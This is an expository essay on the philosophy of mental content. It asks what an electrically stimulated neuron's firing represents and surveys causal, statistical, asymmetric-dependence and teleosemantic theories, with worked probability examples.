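# What a neural signal represents, and whether it keeps its content when it fires out of context

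## The question, and the ideas needed to ask it

A neural representation is a state inside a brain or an artificial neural network that stands for something, such as a place, a face, a movement or the topic of a sentence. Neuroscientists and computer scientists use such states to explain how a system copes with its surroundings. Since the 1970s philosophers have argued over what makes a physical state stand for one thing rather than another, or for anything at all. Motion-tuned cells in the visual system are a standard example. According to the review *Playing the electric light orchestra*, clusters of cells in the brain area called MT or V5 fire faster when something in view moves in one direction, their "preferred" direction, and slower when it moves the opposite way. One would ordinarily say that a cell that fires fastest for upward movement represents upward movement.

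Suppose an animal is looking at a scene in which nothing moves, and an experimenter passes a small current through an electrode next to that cell. The cell fires just as it does when something rises. What does the firing represent? It might represent upward movement, wrongly, since there is none. It might represent the current, since the current produced it. It might represent nothing, much as a gauge measures nothing while someone pushes its needle with a finger. Or the answer may depend on what the rest of the brain does with the signal. Asking the subject does not settle the question, because a report shows what the firing led to, and philosophers disagree about whether a signal's content depends on what it leads to. For example, two patients reported movement that was not there when Rauschecker, Dastjerdi and colleagues (2011) stimulated the human counterpart of MT in *Illusions of Visual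 Motion Elicited by Electrical Stimulation of Human MT Complex*.

### Vehicle, content and target

A vehicle is the physical state that represents something, and its content is what it represents. Martínez (2025) explains in *Mental Representation* that the word "vehicle" is useful because it lets us discuss a state without assuming what it represents, or whether it represents anything. We need that neutrality in the electrode case, where we suppose that the vehicle is the same as usual and ask whether it still has its usual content.

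The puzzle about content assumes that artificial firing resembles natural firing closely enough for the rest of the brain to respond to both in the same way. Researchers usually identify vehicles by their effects on later processing, and a current that spreads through tissue excites many cells together, so the resulting pattern may match none that a moving object ever produces. A critic could then reply that the usual vehicle never occurred, so there is no puzzle about its content.

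A vehicle's content determines when it is accurate. If a cell's firing represents that something is moving upward in a certain part of the visual field, the firing is accurate when something is moving upward there and in error when nothing is. A kind of signal is a type, and each occurrence of it is a token, so a single cell produces a great many tokens of one type over its lifetime. On most theories of content, the type has a content and every token inherits it. Out-of-context firing, the occurrence of a signal without its usual cause, surroundings or users, makes this inheritance doubtful, though it seems a safe assumption when all the tokens come about in the same way.

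A signal's content also differs from what the philosopher Robert Cummins calls its target, the thing the signal is applied to on a given occasion. Karen Neander illustrates the difference in the 2021 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. Out of the corner of your eye, you see crumpled paper blowing down the street, and you see it as a cat. The vehicle is a state of your brain, its content is *cat*, and its target is the paper. You have misrepresented the paper, because misrepresentation requires a vehicle whose content does not fit its target. In the electrode case, the natural candidate for a target is the patch of the scene that the cell ordinarily responds to. If the firing has that target and keeps its usual content, it is in error. But a theory that explains a signal's content need not explain how it gets its target, and a token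 could in principle keep its content while having no target in the present scene.

### Why correlation falls short of representation

Experimenters usually work out what a cell represents by showing the animal many movements and seeing which one correlates with the fastest firing. This is a problem because correlations are so common. The number of rings in a stump correlates with the age of the tree, but, as Martínez observes, nothing in the tree reads them. On the view he describes, a representation mediates between a producer, the mechanism that generates it, and a consumer, the mechanism that uses it, and tree rings have no consumer within the tree.

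*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways scientists and philosophers use the word "representation" into three levels. It does not rank the levels as better or worse, since each suits different research. The difference matters here because a single firing can count as a representation at one level but not at another.

At Level 1, representations are information, so an internal state represents anything it statistically depends on, provided the dependence is not spurious. By this standard, heart rate represents excitement, and causes and effects represent each other. This makes representation easy to detect but leaves its content badly underdetermined. A simple cell in the primary visual cortex, which responds to a bright patch beside a dark one, correlates with an edge in the image, with the boundary between two objects and with a small element of a texture, so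 at Level 1 it plausibly represents all of them. Level 1 also provides no principle for identifying errors. Baker and colleagues imagine a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering her eyes. She reaches left for an object on her right, and we would want to say that her visual system has got the object's location wrong. Yet her brain states depend on the visual stimulus as fully as anyone else's do, so a measure of information would not detect the error.

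Level 2 adds usability. The information has to bear on something the system needs to do, and it has to be in a format that other parts of the system could plausibly use. Researchers often test for such a format with a linear decoder, a simple program that computes a weighted sum of many cells' activity, with fixed weights. The signals leaving the retina contain enough information to identify an object, but a linear decoder can't extract it until later stages of the visual system have transformed it. Level 2 also introduces a notion of error. Suppose, with Baker and colleagues, that the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, responded in exactly the same way to electrical outlets that look like faces. At Level 1, the activity perfectly represents *face or face-like object*. At Level 2, if a researcher assumes that the task is to identify other people, the response to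 an outlet is a mistake. But Level 2 offers no way to settle a disagreement about which task is the right one.

At Level 3, a state is a representation only if it is used, meaning that it makes a causal difference to later processing or to behaviour. Baker and colleagues describe someone who watches a field of moving dots and judges which way most of them are going. Many neural states carry information about direction, including the directions of single dots and of small clusters. All of these states are representations at Level 2, but only those that contribute to the judgement are representations at Level 3. Neuroscientists count MT among them partly because interventions on MT change a monkey's decisions in similar tasks.

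What a cell's firing represents when an electrode causes it depends on the level. If someone in a laboratory keeps switching a current on and off, the cell's firing carries excellent information about the switch, so on a strict Level 1 reading the switch is part of what the firing represents. At Level 2, the answer depends on the task the researcher has in mind. At Level 3, the firing represents something if the animal's judgement follows it, whatever caused the firing.

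Even Level 3 does not settle what a signal represents. Cells in a frog's optic tectum respond to small moving dark spots and help cause the snap at prey, but researchers still dispute whether the cells represent *frog food* or *small moving object*. Baker and colleagues also compare two disturbances of this circuit. A stroke might alter the snap, and so might an experimenter who stimulates just the right cells and makes the frog hallucinate a worm. Both act through the circuit, but only the hallucinated worm has its effect in virtue of a content. Baker and colleagues concede that causal mediation alone cannot capture this difference. A theory of content has to add some further condition to use, and rival theories disagree about which one.

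### The problem of error

Philosophers put misrepresentation near the centre of the problem of explaining representation, for a reason that goes back to Paul Grice. Smoke in an unspoiled forest means fire in the sense that, if there is smoke, there is or was a fire. This natural meaning cannot be false. A patient's spots may mean measles, but if she turns out not to have measles, then they never meant it. The sentence "Colleen has measles", by contrast, means the same thing whether or not Colleen is ill, so it can be false. Thoughts can be false in the same way, and a theory that explains only how states correlate with the world does not explain how.

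The simplest attempt to get from one to the other is what Jerry Fodor named the crude causal theory. A token of a mental symbol denotes whatever caused it, and the type expresses the property whose instances reliably cause its tokens. So the dog symbol means *dog* because dogs cause its tokens. Cummins (1989), in *Covariance II*, shows that this theory leaves no room for mistakes. Suppose a cat called Graycat mistakenly causes a token of the dog symbol. For this to be a mistake, the symbol must mean *dog*. But on the theory, causes fix meaning, and a cat has just caused the symbol, so it must mean *dog or cat*, or at least *dog or Graycat*. Graycat fits that description, so there was no mistake. In Cummins's phrase, misrepresentation is "always upstaged by a redescription of the alleged content". Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the content becomes a disjunction.

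Cummins gives two reasons why a defender can't save the crude theory by counting only reliable causes and dismissing Graycat as an unreliable one. First, if the circumstances are described in enough detail (this light, this angle, this cat), the same cause will reliably have the same effect. Second, some errors are systematic. If someone regularly mistakes shrews for mice, shrews reliably set off their mouse symbol, so on the crude theory they make no error.

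On the crude theory, the electrode adds an unwanted alternative to what the MT cell represents. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, list microelectrodes, a dose of LSD, a brain tumour and random quantum fluctuations among the things that might trigger a dog symbol but should not normally help to determine what it means. The crude theory does let the electrode count, so the stimulated cell represents *upward movement or current*, and its signal is true. The theory avoids attributing a false signal to the animal only because, on this theory, no signal could be false.

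An obvious repair is to let only the causes that operate under good conditions, such as decent light, a clear view and no electrodes, determine the content. Theories built on the typical trigger then face the question of whether anyone can specify those conditions without already assuming what the signal means. But Fodor raised a difficulty in 1984 that would remain even if someone could. If a type of neural firing means *dog* under good conditions, we still need a reason to think that its instances mean *dog* under bad ones. One could equally hold that in poor light the same firing means *dog or fox*. The same difficulty arises when an electrode makes the cell fire.

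The disjunction problem also arises when no one has made an error. Asking someone "What kind of animal is named Fido?" may set off her dog symbol, and the crude theory then has to include the question in the symbol's content, along with dogs. But as Adams and Aizawa point out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, the person who hears the question has no false belief. She is merely thinking of dogs when none is around. A signal can therefore occur without the thing it stands for and without being a mistake, so a theory that counted every such case as an error would fail as badly as one that allowed no errors.

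### Selected function and causal role

Many theorists try to exclude the unwanted causes by appealing to function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Its function is to pump, even though doctors find the noise useful. If we could identify a signal's function in the same way, we could tell which of its many causes and effects matter to its content. There are two notions of function, and they differ on whether something that no longer works still has its function.

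A selected function is the effect that explains why evolution, learning or training kept things of a certain type, or made more of them. Neander defines the function of a bodily organ as whatever earlier organs of its type did that contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors and so led natural selection to favour the genes behind it. Other theorists extend the idea to selection within a single lifetime. Fred Dretske appeals to conditioning, and Justin Garson to brain processes that keep some connections and eliminate others. In each version, an item's function depends on the history of its type.

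A causal role, by contrast, depends only on the present. It consists of what now tends to cause a state and what that state now tends to cause in its system. A man's damaged pineal gland, for example, may no longer be able to secrete melatonin. Secreting melatonin is still its selected function, because natural selection favoured earlier pineal glands for secreting it, so one can say that the gland is failing to perform its function. If its function consists in its present dispositions, secreting melatonin is no longer among its functions, so its inability to do so does not count as a malfunction.

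The contrast needs a small qualification, because a theorist of causal roles can describe a gland that retains the disposition but fails to secrete one night because a drug blocks it. She cannot describe a gland that has lost the disposition and still ought to have it. Peter Schulte and Neander accordingly write, in the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), that causal-role functions rule out "an important kind of malfunctioning". Some of their opponents answer that biology can do without the notion of malfunction. Others propose that to malfunction is to be statistically unusual, so the damaged gland counts as abnormal compared with everyone else's. That proposal handles rare defects well enough, but it implies that a disease would cease to be a disorder if it struck most of a species.

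Malfunction interests theorists of content because a malfunctioning thing falls short of a standard, as a false signal does. But a signal can be false without anything being broken. The stimulated MT cell is healthy. A theorist of selected functions can say that responding to currents is not part of what such cells are for, so the current does not enter into the content and the firing still means *upward movement*. A theorist of causal roles may reach the same conclusion because the cell's connections to the rest of the brain are intact and its firing has the usual effects. But the cell is also disposed to fire when a current passes, and this theorist has to explain why that disposition should not also help fix the content. Cases in which the two notions of function give the same answer are poor tests of either. Better tests keep the history and change the present role, or keep the role and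 remove the history.

### Five ways for a signal to be out of context

A signal can fire out of context in several situations, which differ in what is missing. When an electrode triggers the firing, the cause is artificial but the rest of the system stays as it was. Light, drugs and tumours can do the same, and so can researchers who alter a language model's internal states to see whether its output changes.

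In other cases the causes are natural but the input or the body has changed. Examples include a person wearing prism glasses and the part of the visual cortex that comes to respond to written words. Baker and colleagues cite the proposal that this region may have evolved to represent faces and objects and that learning to read recycles it. In such cases a signal may at first keep its old content and misrepresent what is there, then acquire a new content that is correct. A theory should give some idea of when this change happens.

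A third group is signals that occur offline, during planning, memory, imagery or sleep, when what they normally track is absent. Place cells, which fire when a rodent is at a particular spot, can also fire in sequences that researchers interpret as imagined routes through a maze, including routes the animal has never taken. In these cases the brain is working normally and no one has interfered with it.

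A state may carry information about direction in a usable format but have no consumer, so that it affects nothing downstream. Whether a consumer is present depends on what counts as one. Baker and colleagues define the user of a representation broadly, as whatever process or entity receives the representation and performs the task in question. This definition includes users outside the head. For example, engineers could use patterns of a person's brain activity as a login signature, and the cognitive content those patterns have for that person would be irrelevant to that purpose.

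Finally, a signal may lack a history. Most defenders of selected functions accept that two physically identical creatures could differ in what their states represent because their pasts differ. Donald Davidson's Swampman, a duplicate of a man that lightning assembles by accident, is the extreme case because he has no relevant past.

The kinds can combine. Rauschecker and colleagues stimulated one patient while his eyes were closed and he was imagining an object he had just seen, and he reported that the imagined object vibrated. This case involves both an artificial cause and offline use.

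### Four questions to ask of each case

The question "What does this firing represent?" combines several questions that can have different answers. The first is whether the token has a content at all, which philosophers call the question of representational status. A signal with no consumer or no history may have none. If the token does have a content, the second question is whether it is the usual content of its type or a different one, such as *current* in place of *upward movement*. The third is whether the content is accurate, which depends on a target as well as a content. Someone who holds that the stimulated cell's firing keeps its usual content will normally say that it is false of the scene in front of the animal, but someone who holds that the firing has no content cannot call it false, because only something with a content can be false.

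The remaining question is whether the system uses the signal as a report, an instruction or a supposition. Martínez distinguishes indicative content, which informs its recipient of something, from imperative content, which gets its recipient to bring something about, and he notes that some representations have both. An instruction can be bad, in that it would be better not to follow it, but it does not misrepresent anything. A supposition makes no claim about the present, so it is not mistaken if the thing supposed is absent.

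How the brain uses a signal can affect whether the signal is accurate, even when its content stays the same. Suppose that a place cell fires and its content is a certain corner of the maze. If the rat's brain uses the firing to track where the rat is, and the rat is somewhere else, the firing is in error. But if the brain uses it to plan a route through that corner, the rat's being somewhere else doesn't make the firing an error.

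## Content from the typical trigger

The most direct way to settle what a signal represents is to identify what usually triggers it. On this view, an MT cell represents upward movement because upward movement ordinarily makes it fire fastest. When something else makes it fire, the firing keeps that content and is false. Unlike the crude causal theory, this view bases a signal's content on only some of its causes, so it needs a criterion for choosing them.

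### The case for the approach

Neuroscientists already work much like this when they map a cell's receptive field, which is the part of the scene and the kind of stimulus that affect the cell. In *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, Artiga and Sebastián credit David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel with pioneering the method in 1959. Artiga and Sebastián reject purely statistical theories of content, but they allow that such theories might capture how neuroscientists reason. In *How Neurons Mean*, Eliasmith (2000) argues that because neuroscientists are comfortable claiming that one thing represents another, a philosopher with a theory of representation has to explain either how they are using the term correctly or how they are misusing it.

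The approach also makes content measurable. Someone who suspects that a group of neurons represents dogs can record from them while varying what the animal sees, tabulate how often each response occurs with each stimulus, and discover that the neurons depend more on something else. Eliasmith (2005), in *Neurosemantics and Categories*, thinks this reduces our reliance on intuitions biased by natural language. He also likes that statistical dependence comes in degrees, so that the more closely the firing follows a dog's position, for example, the more precise the representation is.

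Anyone with the right equipment can record a cell's response probabilities now, whereas a theorist of selected functions has to know, or guess, what a mechanism did for the animal's ancestors or for the animal earlier in its life. A theory that bases content on the typical trigger also allows fewer contents than Level 1 of Baker and colleagues' scheme, because it ranks a cell's statistical dependences and keeps only the strongest.

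### From certainty to the strongest dependence

Fred Dretske set a much stricter standard in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). As Artiga and Sebastián state his definition, a state R carries the information that S, given background conditions k, if and only if

P(S | R, k) = 1 and P(S | k) < 1.

So R has to make S certain, and the background conditions alone have to leave S uncertain. These background or "channel" conditions include the state of the link between source and signal. For example, a ringing doorbell carries the information that someone is pressing the button, provided the wires have no short circuit.

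The definition rules out error, since if a cell's firing carries the information that something is moving upward, something must be moving upward. It also excludes most real neurons, which sometimes fire spontaneously, unless we count the absence of spontaneous firing as one of the channel conditions. Dretske tried to allow for error by letting only a learning period fix a signal's content, so that later firings could be false. Fodor objected, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that if a fox had appeared just before training ended, it would have set off the dog signal too, so we could just as well say that the learner acquired a signal for *dog or fox*. The same objection applies to an electrode that an experimenter might have switched on during training. Dretske's later theory relies on functions instead.

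More recent statistical theories don't require certainty. Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018) point out in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning* that if a belief's content is whatever it positively correlates with, misrepresentation is possible. But positive correlation alone gives a signal far too many contents, as at Level 1.

Marius Usher's solution, in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001), is to compare probabilities. A state R represents S if two conditions hold:

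1. P(R | S) > P(R | S*) for every rival stimulus S*
2. P(S | R) > P(S | R*) for every rival state R*

The first condition requires S to be more likely than any other stimulus to produce R. If dogs, wolves and fat cats can all set off a dog signal, but dogs do so most reliably, this condition selects dogs. The second requires R to be better evidence of S than any other state in the system. Under this condition, a general mammal signal doesn't mean *dog*, even if dogs set it off most reliably, because the dog signal is better evidence of a dog.

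In *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, Usher (2004) attributes errors to noise in healthy brains. A vulnerable animal's danger signal may go off mostly when there is no danger. It can still mean *danger*, because danger, when present, is more likely than anything else to set it off.

Eliasmith separates a signal's content, the properties it ascribes, from its referent, the thing it ascribes them to. The referent is the set of causes on which the firing depends most across all stimulus conditions, excluding causes that are part of the nervous system's own computations. He measures this dependence by mutual information, which reflects how closely two variables are related over all their values. He finds the content by looking for the decoder, the rule that best reconstructs the represented signal from the neurons' activity. Suppose a cat sets off someone's dog signal in poor light.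 The signal depends most on dogs across all conditions, but most on the cat in these conditions, so it ascribes the property of being a dog to a cat. Eliasmith excludes the content *dog or this cat* because, across all conditions, this cat is more strongly connected to the cat signal than to the dog signal.

This solution is hard to apply to the electrode case. The brain has a signal for cats but presumably none for electric current, so no other vehicle is a better candidate for representing the current. Eliasmith's treatment of referents also gives an odd result. If the firing depends most on the current at that moment, the current is its referent, and the firing represents the current as moving upward. We would more naturally say that the animal is wrong about something in the scene.

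### Which trials count?

Suppose a cell fires with probability 0.8 when something moves upward and with probability 0.05 when nothing does, and that something moves upward on 10% of trials. In 2,000 trials, the cell will fire about 160 times with upward movement and 90 times without it. The probability of upward movement given a firing is therefore 160/250, or 0.64. The pointwise information, which measures how much a firing raises the probability of upward movement, is log₂(0.64/0.10), or about 2.7 bits.

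Now suppose that an electrode fires the cell on half of the trials, whatever is in view. On those 1,000 trials, the cell fires every time, 100 times with upward movement and 900 times without it. On the other 1,000 trials, it fires 80 times with upward movement and 45 times without it. The probability of upward movement given a firing falls to 180/1,125, or 0.16, and the pointwise information to about 0.7 bits. Yet the cell's connections to the eye are the same as before, and when the current is off, the cell still responds to movement as it did before.

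The current now has a pointwise information of 0.8 bits, slightly more than upward movement has. Whether this problem would disappear if the experimenter rarely used the electrode depends on the measure. Usher's first condition amounts to a comparison of pointwise information. Mutual information, which Eliasmith uses, is the average of pointwise information over all combinations of stimulus and response, weighted by how often each occurs.

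| | No electrode | Current on 1 trial in 1,000 | Current on half of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of upward movement given firing | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Pointwise information about upward movement | 2.7 bits | 2.7 bits | 0.7 bits |
| Pointwise information about current | – | 3.0 bits | 0.8 bits |
| Mutual information with upward movement | 0.21 bits | 0.21 bits | 0.04 bits |
| Mutual information with current | – | 0.003 bits | 0.72 bits |

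The current scores higher than upward movement on the pointwise measure, even when it is on for only one trial in a thousand, because it makes the cell fire every time and upward movement does so only four times in five. On the averaged measure, upward movement scores higher than the current when the current is rare and lower when it is common.

Usher could appeal to his second condition. A current spreads to neighbouring cells, so their firing may be just as good evidence of it, in which case this cell's firing doesn't represent it. But neighbouring MT cells often share a preferred direction, so their firing is also about equally good evidence of upward movement. By the same reasoning, this cell's firing wouldn't represent upward movement either. Artiga and Sebastián list redundant representations among their general objections to theories of this kind.

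Whether a cell misrepresents when it fires out of context therefore depends on which trials we count. The stimulated cell falsely represents upward movement if we leave out the trials with current, but truly represents current if we include enough of them. The mathematics doesn't determine which trials to count, because Shannon information presupposes a probability distribution over events, as Isaac (2018) notes.

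Usher suggests a neutral context, in which the situations that favour one candidate balance those that favour another. This can work for dogs and foxes, but it is hard to see what would balance an electrode. Eliasmith suggests identifying stimulus conditions by the physical variables that relate the referent to the representation, such as distance, illumination and relative velocity. This seems to exclude the electrode, which is not a way of viewing a moving object, but only if we have already taken the moving object as the candidate referent. If we take the current instead, the relevant variables are the strength of the pulse and the distance from the electrode to the cell.

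We also have to choose the period over which we measure what a cell correlates with. Usher discusses an experiment by Freedman and colleagues (2001), who trained monkeys to tell cats from dogs and then changed the task. Some cells in the prefrontal cortex that had responded to cats came to respond to animals with long legs. Over the whole of training, such a cell might depend more on cats, but Usher holds that it now represents long-legged animals because it now correlates with them. This seems reasonable if we want to explain what the monkey does today. But if only the present counts, we also have to count firing caused by an electrode implanted this week.

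Artiga and Sebastián raise a similar worry about letting content depend on how common things are. Predators avoid droneflies, which are harmless, because they look like honeybees. Suppose that bees and droneflies each set off a predator's "bee" signal with probability 0.6, and that 60% of these insects are droneflies. Droneflies will then cause most of the signal's firings. But if the signal meant *dronefly*, we couldn't explain why the predator avoids the insect. Artiga and Sebastián also object that, on statistical theories, one could change what an animal represents just by killing some bees.

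Usher's first condition is less vulnerable to this complaint than they suggest, because killing bees does not change the probability that a bee will set off the signal. But the condition leaves bees and droneflies tied, and it would favour droneflies if bees evolved to look less like typical bees. The natural way to break the tie is to say that bees are dangerous and droneflies are not, but this difference explains why the signal is useful to the predator and does not affect how reliably either insect triggers it.

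### Can we name good conditions without appealing to function?

Another option is to count only what triggers a signal under favourable conditions. Piccinini (2022), in *Situated Neural Representations*, proposes that the content of a neuron or group of neurons is what it responds to most "under relatively good sensory conditions". The idea goes back at least to Dennis Stampe, who in 1977 called these fidelity conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with tree rings. A tree may fail to add a ring in a terrible year, so twelve rings mean twelve years only if the weather was normal. Similarly, normal conditions for a brain would exclude electrodes and hallucinogens.

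If "normal" means usual, then poor light is normal for an animal that is active at dusk, and electrical current is normal for a cell that receives it on half of all trials. "Normal" could also mean working properly. Stimulation by an electrode is then abnormal however often it happens, but this definition relies on the cell's function.

Perhaps we could avoid both senses by listing physical conditions, such as bright light, a short distance, nothing in the way and no electrodes. We would still need a reason for choosing that list. The height of a column of mercury in a glass tube, for example, depends on both temperature and atmospheric pressure. It is a good guide to temperature when the pressure is steady, and to pressure when the temperature is steady, so which condition is good depends on whether we are using the tube as a thermometer or as a pressure gauge. The same is true of the cell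 in the example. If we put the animal in total darkness and leave the electrode on its schedule, about 95% of the cell's firings will come from the current, which makes darkness an excellent condition for detecting current, though a poor one for detecting movement.

Even a well-chosen list would leave some difficulties. Fodor asked why a signal that only dogs cause in good conditions should mean *dog* rather than *dog in good light at a short distance*. Good conditions also don't rule out the intermediate steps between an object and the signal as candidates for what it represents. Whenever a moving object drives an MT cell through the eye, a moving image on the retina does so too. Piccinini answers the second difficulty by noting that animals move. When an animal turns its eyes, the image shifts across the retina even if the object stays still. An animal that has to predict what will happen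 next and act on its prediction does better to track the object. This answer is plausible for an animal, but it relies on how the animal uses the signal as well as on what triggers it.

Piccinini does appeal to functions. He places his proposal within informational teleosemantics, which holds that a representation's content is the information it has the function of carrying. He takes a function to be a stable contribution to survival, development, reproduction or helping others, and, unlike Neander, he does not base the functions of representations on evolution. According to a note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such appeals to function blur the line between causal and teleological theories.

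Function also matters to Piccinini's account of error. He holds that a system misrepresents a stimulus when it activates one representation while another available to it would make better predictions. Suppose an animal activates its cow representation in front of a horse on a dark night. That representation predicts that the thing will moo and look more like a cow from closer up, and a properly functioning system will correct itself when these predictions fail. By this standard, the stimulated MT cell misrepresents, because it leads the brain to predict a change in the scene that does not happen, and a representation of a still scene would have predicted better. This verdict seems right, but it depends on the cell's effect on prediction, which we could not have learned from a list of its typical triggers.

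### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor wanted a theory that appealed neither to good conditions nor to functions. He published one in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and refined it in 1990. According to the theory, a signal's mistaken causes depend on its proper cause. Foxes can set off a dog signal only because dogs can, since we mistake foxes for dogs. Dogs could still set off the signal if foxes could not. The signal means *dog* because the dependence runs in only one direction. A question about an animal called Fido can likewise make us think of dogs only because dogs themselves can.

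As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the theory, a signal means X if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that Xs cause the signal.
2. If anything else actually causes the signal, in virtue of being the kind of thing it is, then its power to do so depends asymmetrically on the power of Xs.
3. This dependence holds at a single time and is not merely a fact about the past.

The third condition is meant to exclude cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so earlier, but we don't want to conclude that salivation means *food*. If food stopped causing salivation now, the bell would not immediately stop causing it. The bell's effect depends on food's past effect rather than its current one, which is the wrong kind of dependence.

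Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa objected in 1994 that the theory fails when an electrode can also make the cell fire. If we cut the connection between the eye and the MT cell, upward movement no longer makes the cell fire, but the electrode's current still does. The current's power to make the cell fire therefore doesn't depend on movement's power to do so. The second condition fails, and the theory doesn't assign the content *upward movement* to the cell. Since an experimenter could presumably induce almost any brain event artificially, the second condition would rarely or never hold.

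The dependence may even run the wrong way. An electrode and the cell's natural inputs both act by changing the voltage across its membrane. If voltage changes no longer made the cell fire, movement couldn't make it fire either. But we could stop movement from affecting the cell while leaving it sensitive to voltage. By Fodor's test, this suggests that the cell represents its own voltage. Fodor discussed a version of this problem in which a dog causes the dog signal by way of a visual pattern. If the pattern could no longer cause the signal, neither could the dog, but the pattern could still cause it if dogs looked different.

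Another objection is that the asymmetry itself needs explaining. The signal is a physical event in the brain, and it is not obvious why foxes should be able to cause it only because dogs can. Fodor can't answer that the signal means *dog* and that we associate foxes with dogs, because he needs the asymmetry to explain why the signal means *dog*.

Fodor can reply to the electrode objection that the second condition covers only things that actually cause the signal, and almost no brain ever contains an electrode. It does not matter that someone could stimulate a cell if no one does. Robert Rupert's Best Test Theory (1999) has a similar defence. It holds that a mental term refers to the natural kind that is most efficient at causing it, and it counts only a subject's actual encounters.

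The reply lets signals in ordinary brains keep their content, but it doesn't help with the laboratory animal, whose cell the current actually fires. If we apply the condition to that animal, switching on the electrode removes the theory's grounds for saying that the cell represents upward movement, even when real movement later causes it to fire. Fodor could add that his conditions are only sufficient for content, so a signal that fails them may have its content for some other reason. That is consistent, but then we can't use the theory to determine what the stimulated firing represents.

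Fodor might do better to exclude what Adams and Aizawa call "non-psychological interventions" and count only causes that reach the cell through the animal's senses and thoughts. The current would then not count, even while it was on, and the firing would falsely represent upward movement. But he would need a reason to prefer the path through the eye to the path through the electrode, since both make the cell fire. The obvious reason is that the visual system is for seeing, which is a claim about its function.

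## Content from what the signal was selected to do

Teleosemantics is the family of theories on which a signal's content depends on selected functions. To find out what an MT cell's firing represents, a teleosemanticist asks which past effects of such firing led evolution or learning to keep the mechanisms that produce it. The firing therefore does not represent the current, however often the experimenter switches it on.

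On this view, a signal can be false most of the time. Vervet monkeys have an alarm call for eagles, and monkeys that hear it look up. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) imagines callers so cautious that clouds and aeroplanes set off most of these calls. If a needless glance reduces a monkey's fitness by 1 unit and a timely one saves it 500, looking up is beneficial on average as long as more than about one call in 500 is true. Even if 99% of calls were false, selection could preserve the call because of the 1% that were true, so it would still mean *eagle*. Papineau compares the call to sperm, whose function is to fertilise eggs even though nearly all of them die without doing so.

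Teleosemanticists disagree about which part of a signal's history determines its content. Some say the content is what the signal's producer was selected to detect, while others say it is what had to be true for the signal's consumer to do its job.

### Dretske and the magnetic bacteria

In 1986 Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. Indication is as strict as information was in his 1981 theory, so a state can't indicate a condition C when C is absent. But a state that has the function of indicating C can still occur when C is absent, and it then misrepresents.

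Dretske applied this idea to ocean bacteria that need to avoid oxygen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, whose attraction to magnetic north steers the bacteria down into oxygen-free sediment. A bar magnet held nearby can steer them up into water where the oxygen kills them. Like the electrode that stimulates the MT cell, the bar magnet produces the usual internal state without its usual cause.

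Whether the bacteria have made a mistake depends on how we describe the function of their magnetosomes. They have if the function is to indicate where the oxygen-free sediment is, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, because the bar magnet's field is now the local one. We can't choose between these descriptions by looking at the history of selection, since the bacteria's ancestors found the sediment by following the field. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, quotes Dretske's conclusion that such a creature has "no clear and unambiguous capacity for misrepresentation".

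Philosophers call this the problem of distal content, and it affects animals with eyes as much as bacteria. When you see a chair across the room, you represent the chair, which is distal, not the light it reflects or the pattern on your retina, which are proximal. Yet whatever in our past favoured detecting solid objects like chairs also favoured detecting the patterns of light they reflect.

Dretske's solution was to require that the animal have more than one way to detect the same object. Garson illustrates this with a kangaroo rat that can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound. The rat's snake signal can't be about the image or the sound alone, because either one sets it off. The snake is what the two have in common. A critic could still say that the signal represents *snake-like image or snake-like sound*. Dretske's answer was that some animals can learn new signs, such as a smell,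 so no fixed list of signs captures what the signal is for. On Garson's account, the function of the rat's mechanism is to produce the signal in response to whatever signs the rat learns, and that function doesn't specify a particular list of signs.

This solution seems to imply that innate sensory systems cannot misrepresent. In 1988 Dretske appears to have dropped the general requirement that content be learned, though he still thought content could explain behaviour only through learning. The philosopher Stephen Stich summarises this learning as conditioning that makes an internal state cause a movement because the state indicates something, so that indicating that thing becomes the state's function.

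Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's attempt to join correlation and function fails. The vervets' eagle call illustrates one difficulty. If the monkeys have always been as jumpy as Papineau imagines, the probability of an eagle given a call has never been close to 1, so selection can't have favoured the call for indicating eagles in Dretske's sense. Dretske could count the absence of clouds and aeroplanes among the channel conditions, but he would then need a reason for choosing those conditions that didn't assume the call means *eagle*.

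### Neander's function to respond

Karen Neander replaces indication with causation. She counts a system as responding to something when that thing causes the system to do something. If red things cause a visual system to enter a certain state, and selection favoured the system partly because of this, then the system has the function of responding to red and the state represents red.

The problem of distal content returns, because selection also favoured the system for responding to the light that red things reflect. Neander therefore adds a condition. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out her account, a sensory or perceptual representation R, in a system S, has the content *C is present*, and not *P is present*, where P is a more proximal cause, if:

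1. Selection favoured S for producing R in response to C.
2. If selection favoured S for producing R in response to both C and P, then it favoured the response to P because this was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

The second condition solves the voltage problem in Fodor's theory. An MT cell responds to voltage changes across its membrane as a means of responding to movement, but not the other way round, so its firing represents movement. The conditions also suggest a definite content for the magnetosomes, if bacteria have representations at all. The absence of oxygen does not turn the magnets, so they can't have the function of responding to it. They respond to the local field, arguably as a means of responding to the Earth's field. In that case the bar magnet does fool the bacterium, but about the direction of north rather than oxygen.

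Garson reports a counterexample to Neander's account from Peter Schulte. In this hypothetical case, an insect turns red whenever it eats potassium. Toads need potassium, so they evolve to snap at these insects only when they are red. Potassium causes the colour, and the toad responds to the colour as a means of responding to the potassium. By Neander's second condition, the toad's signal means *potassium-rich*. But Neander wants perceptual signals to represent surface properties, such as colour and shape.

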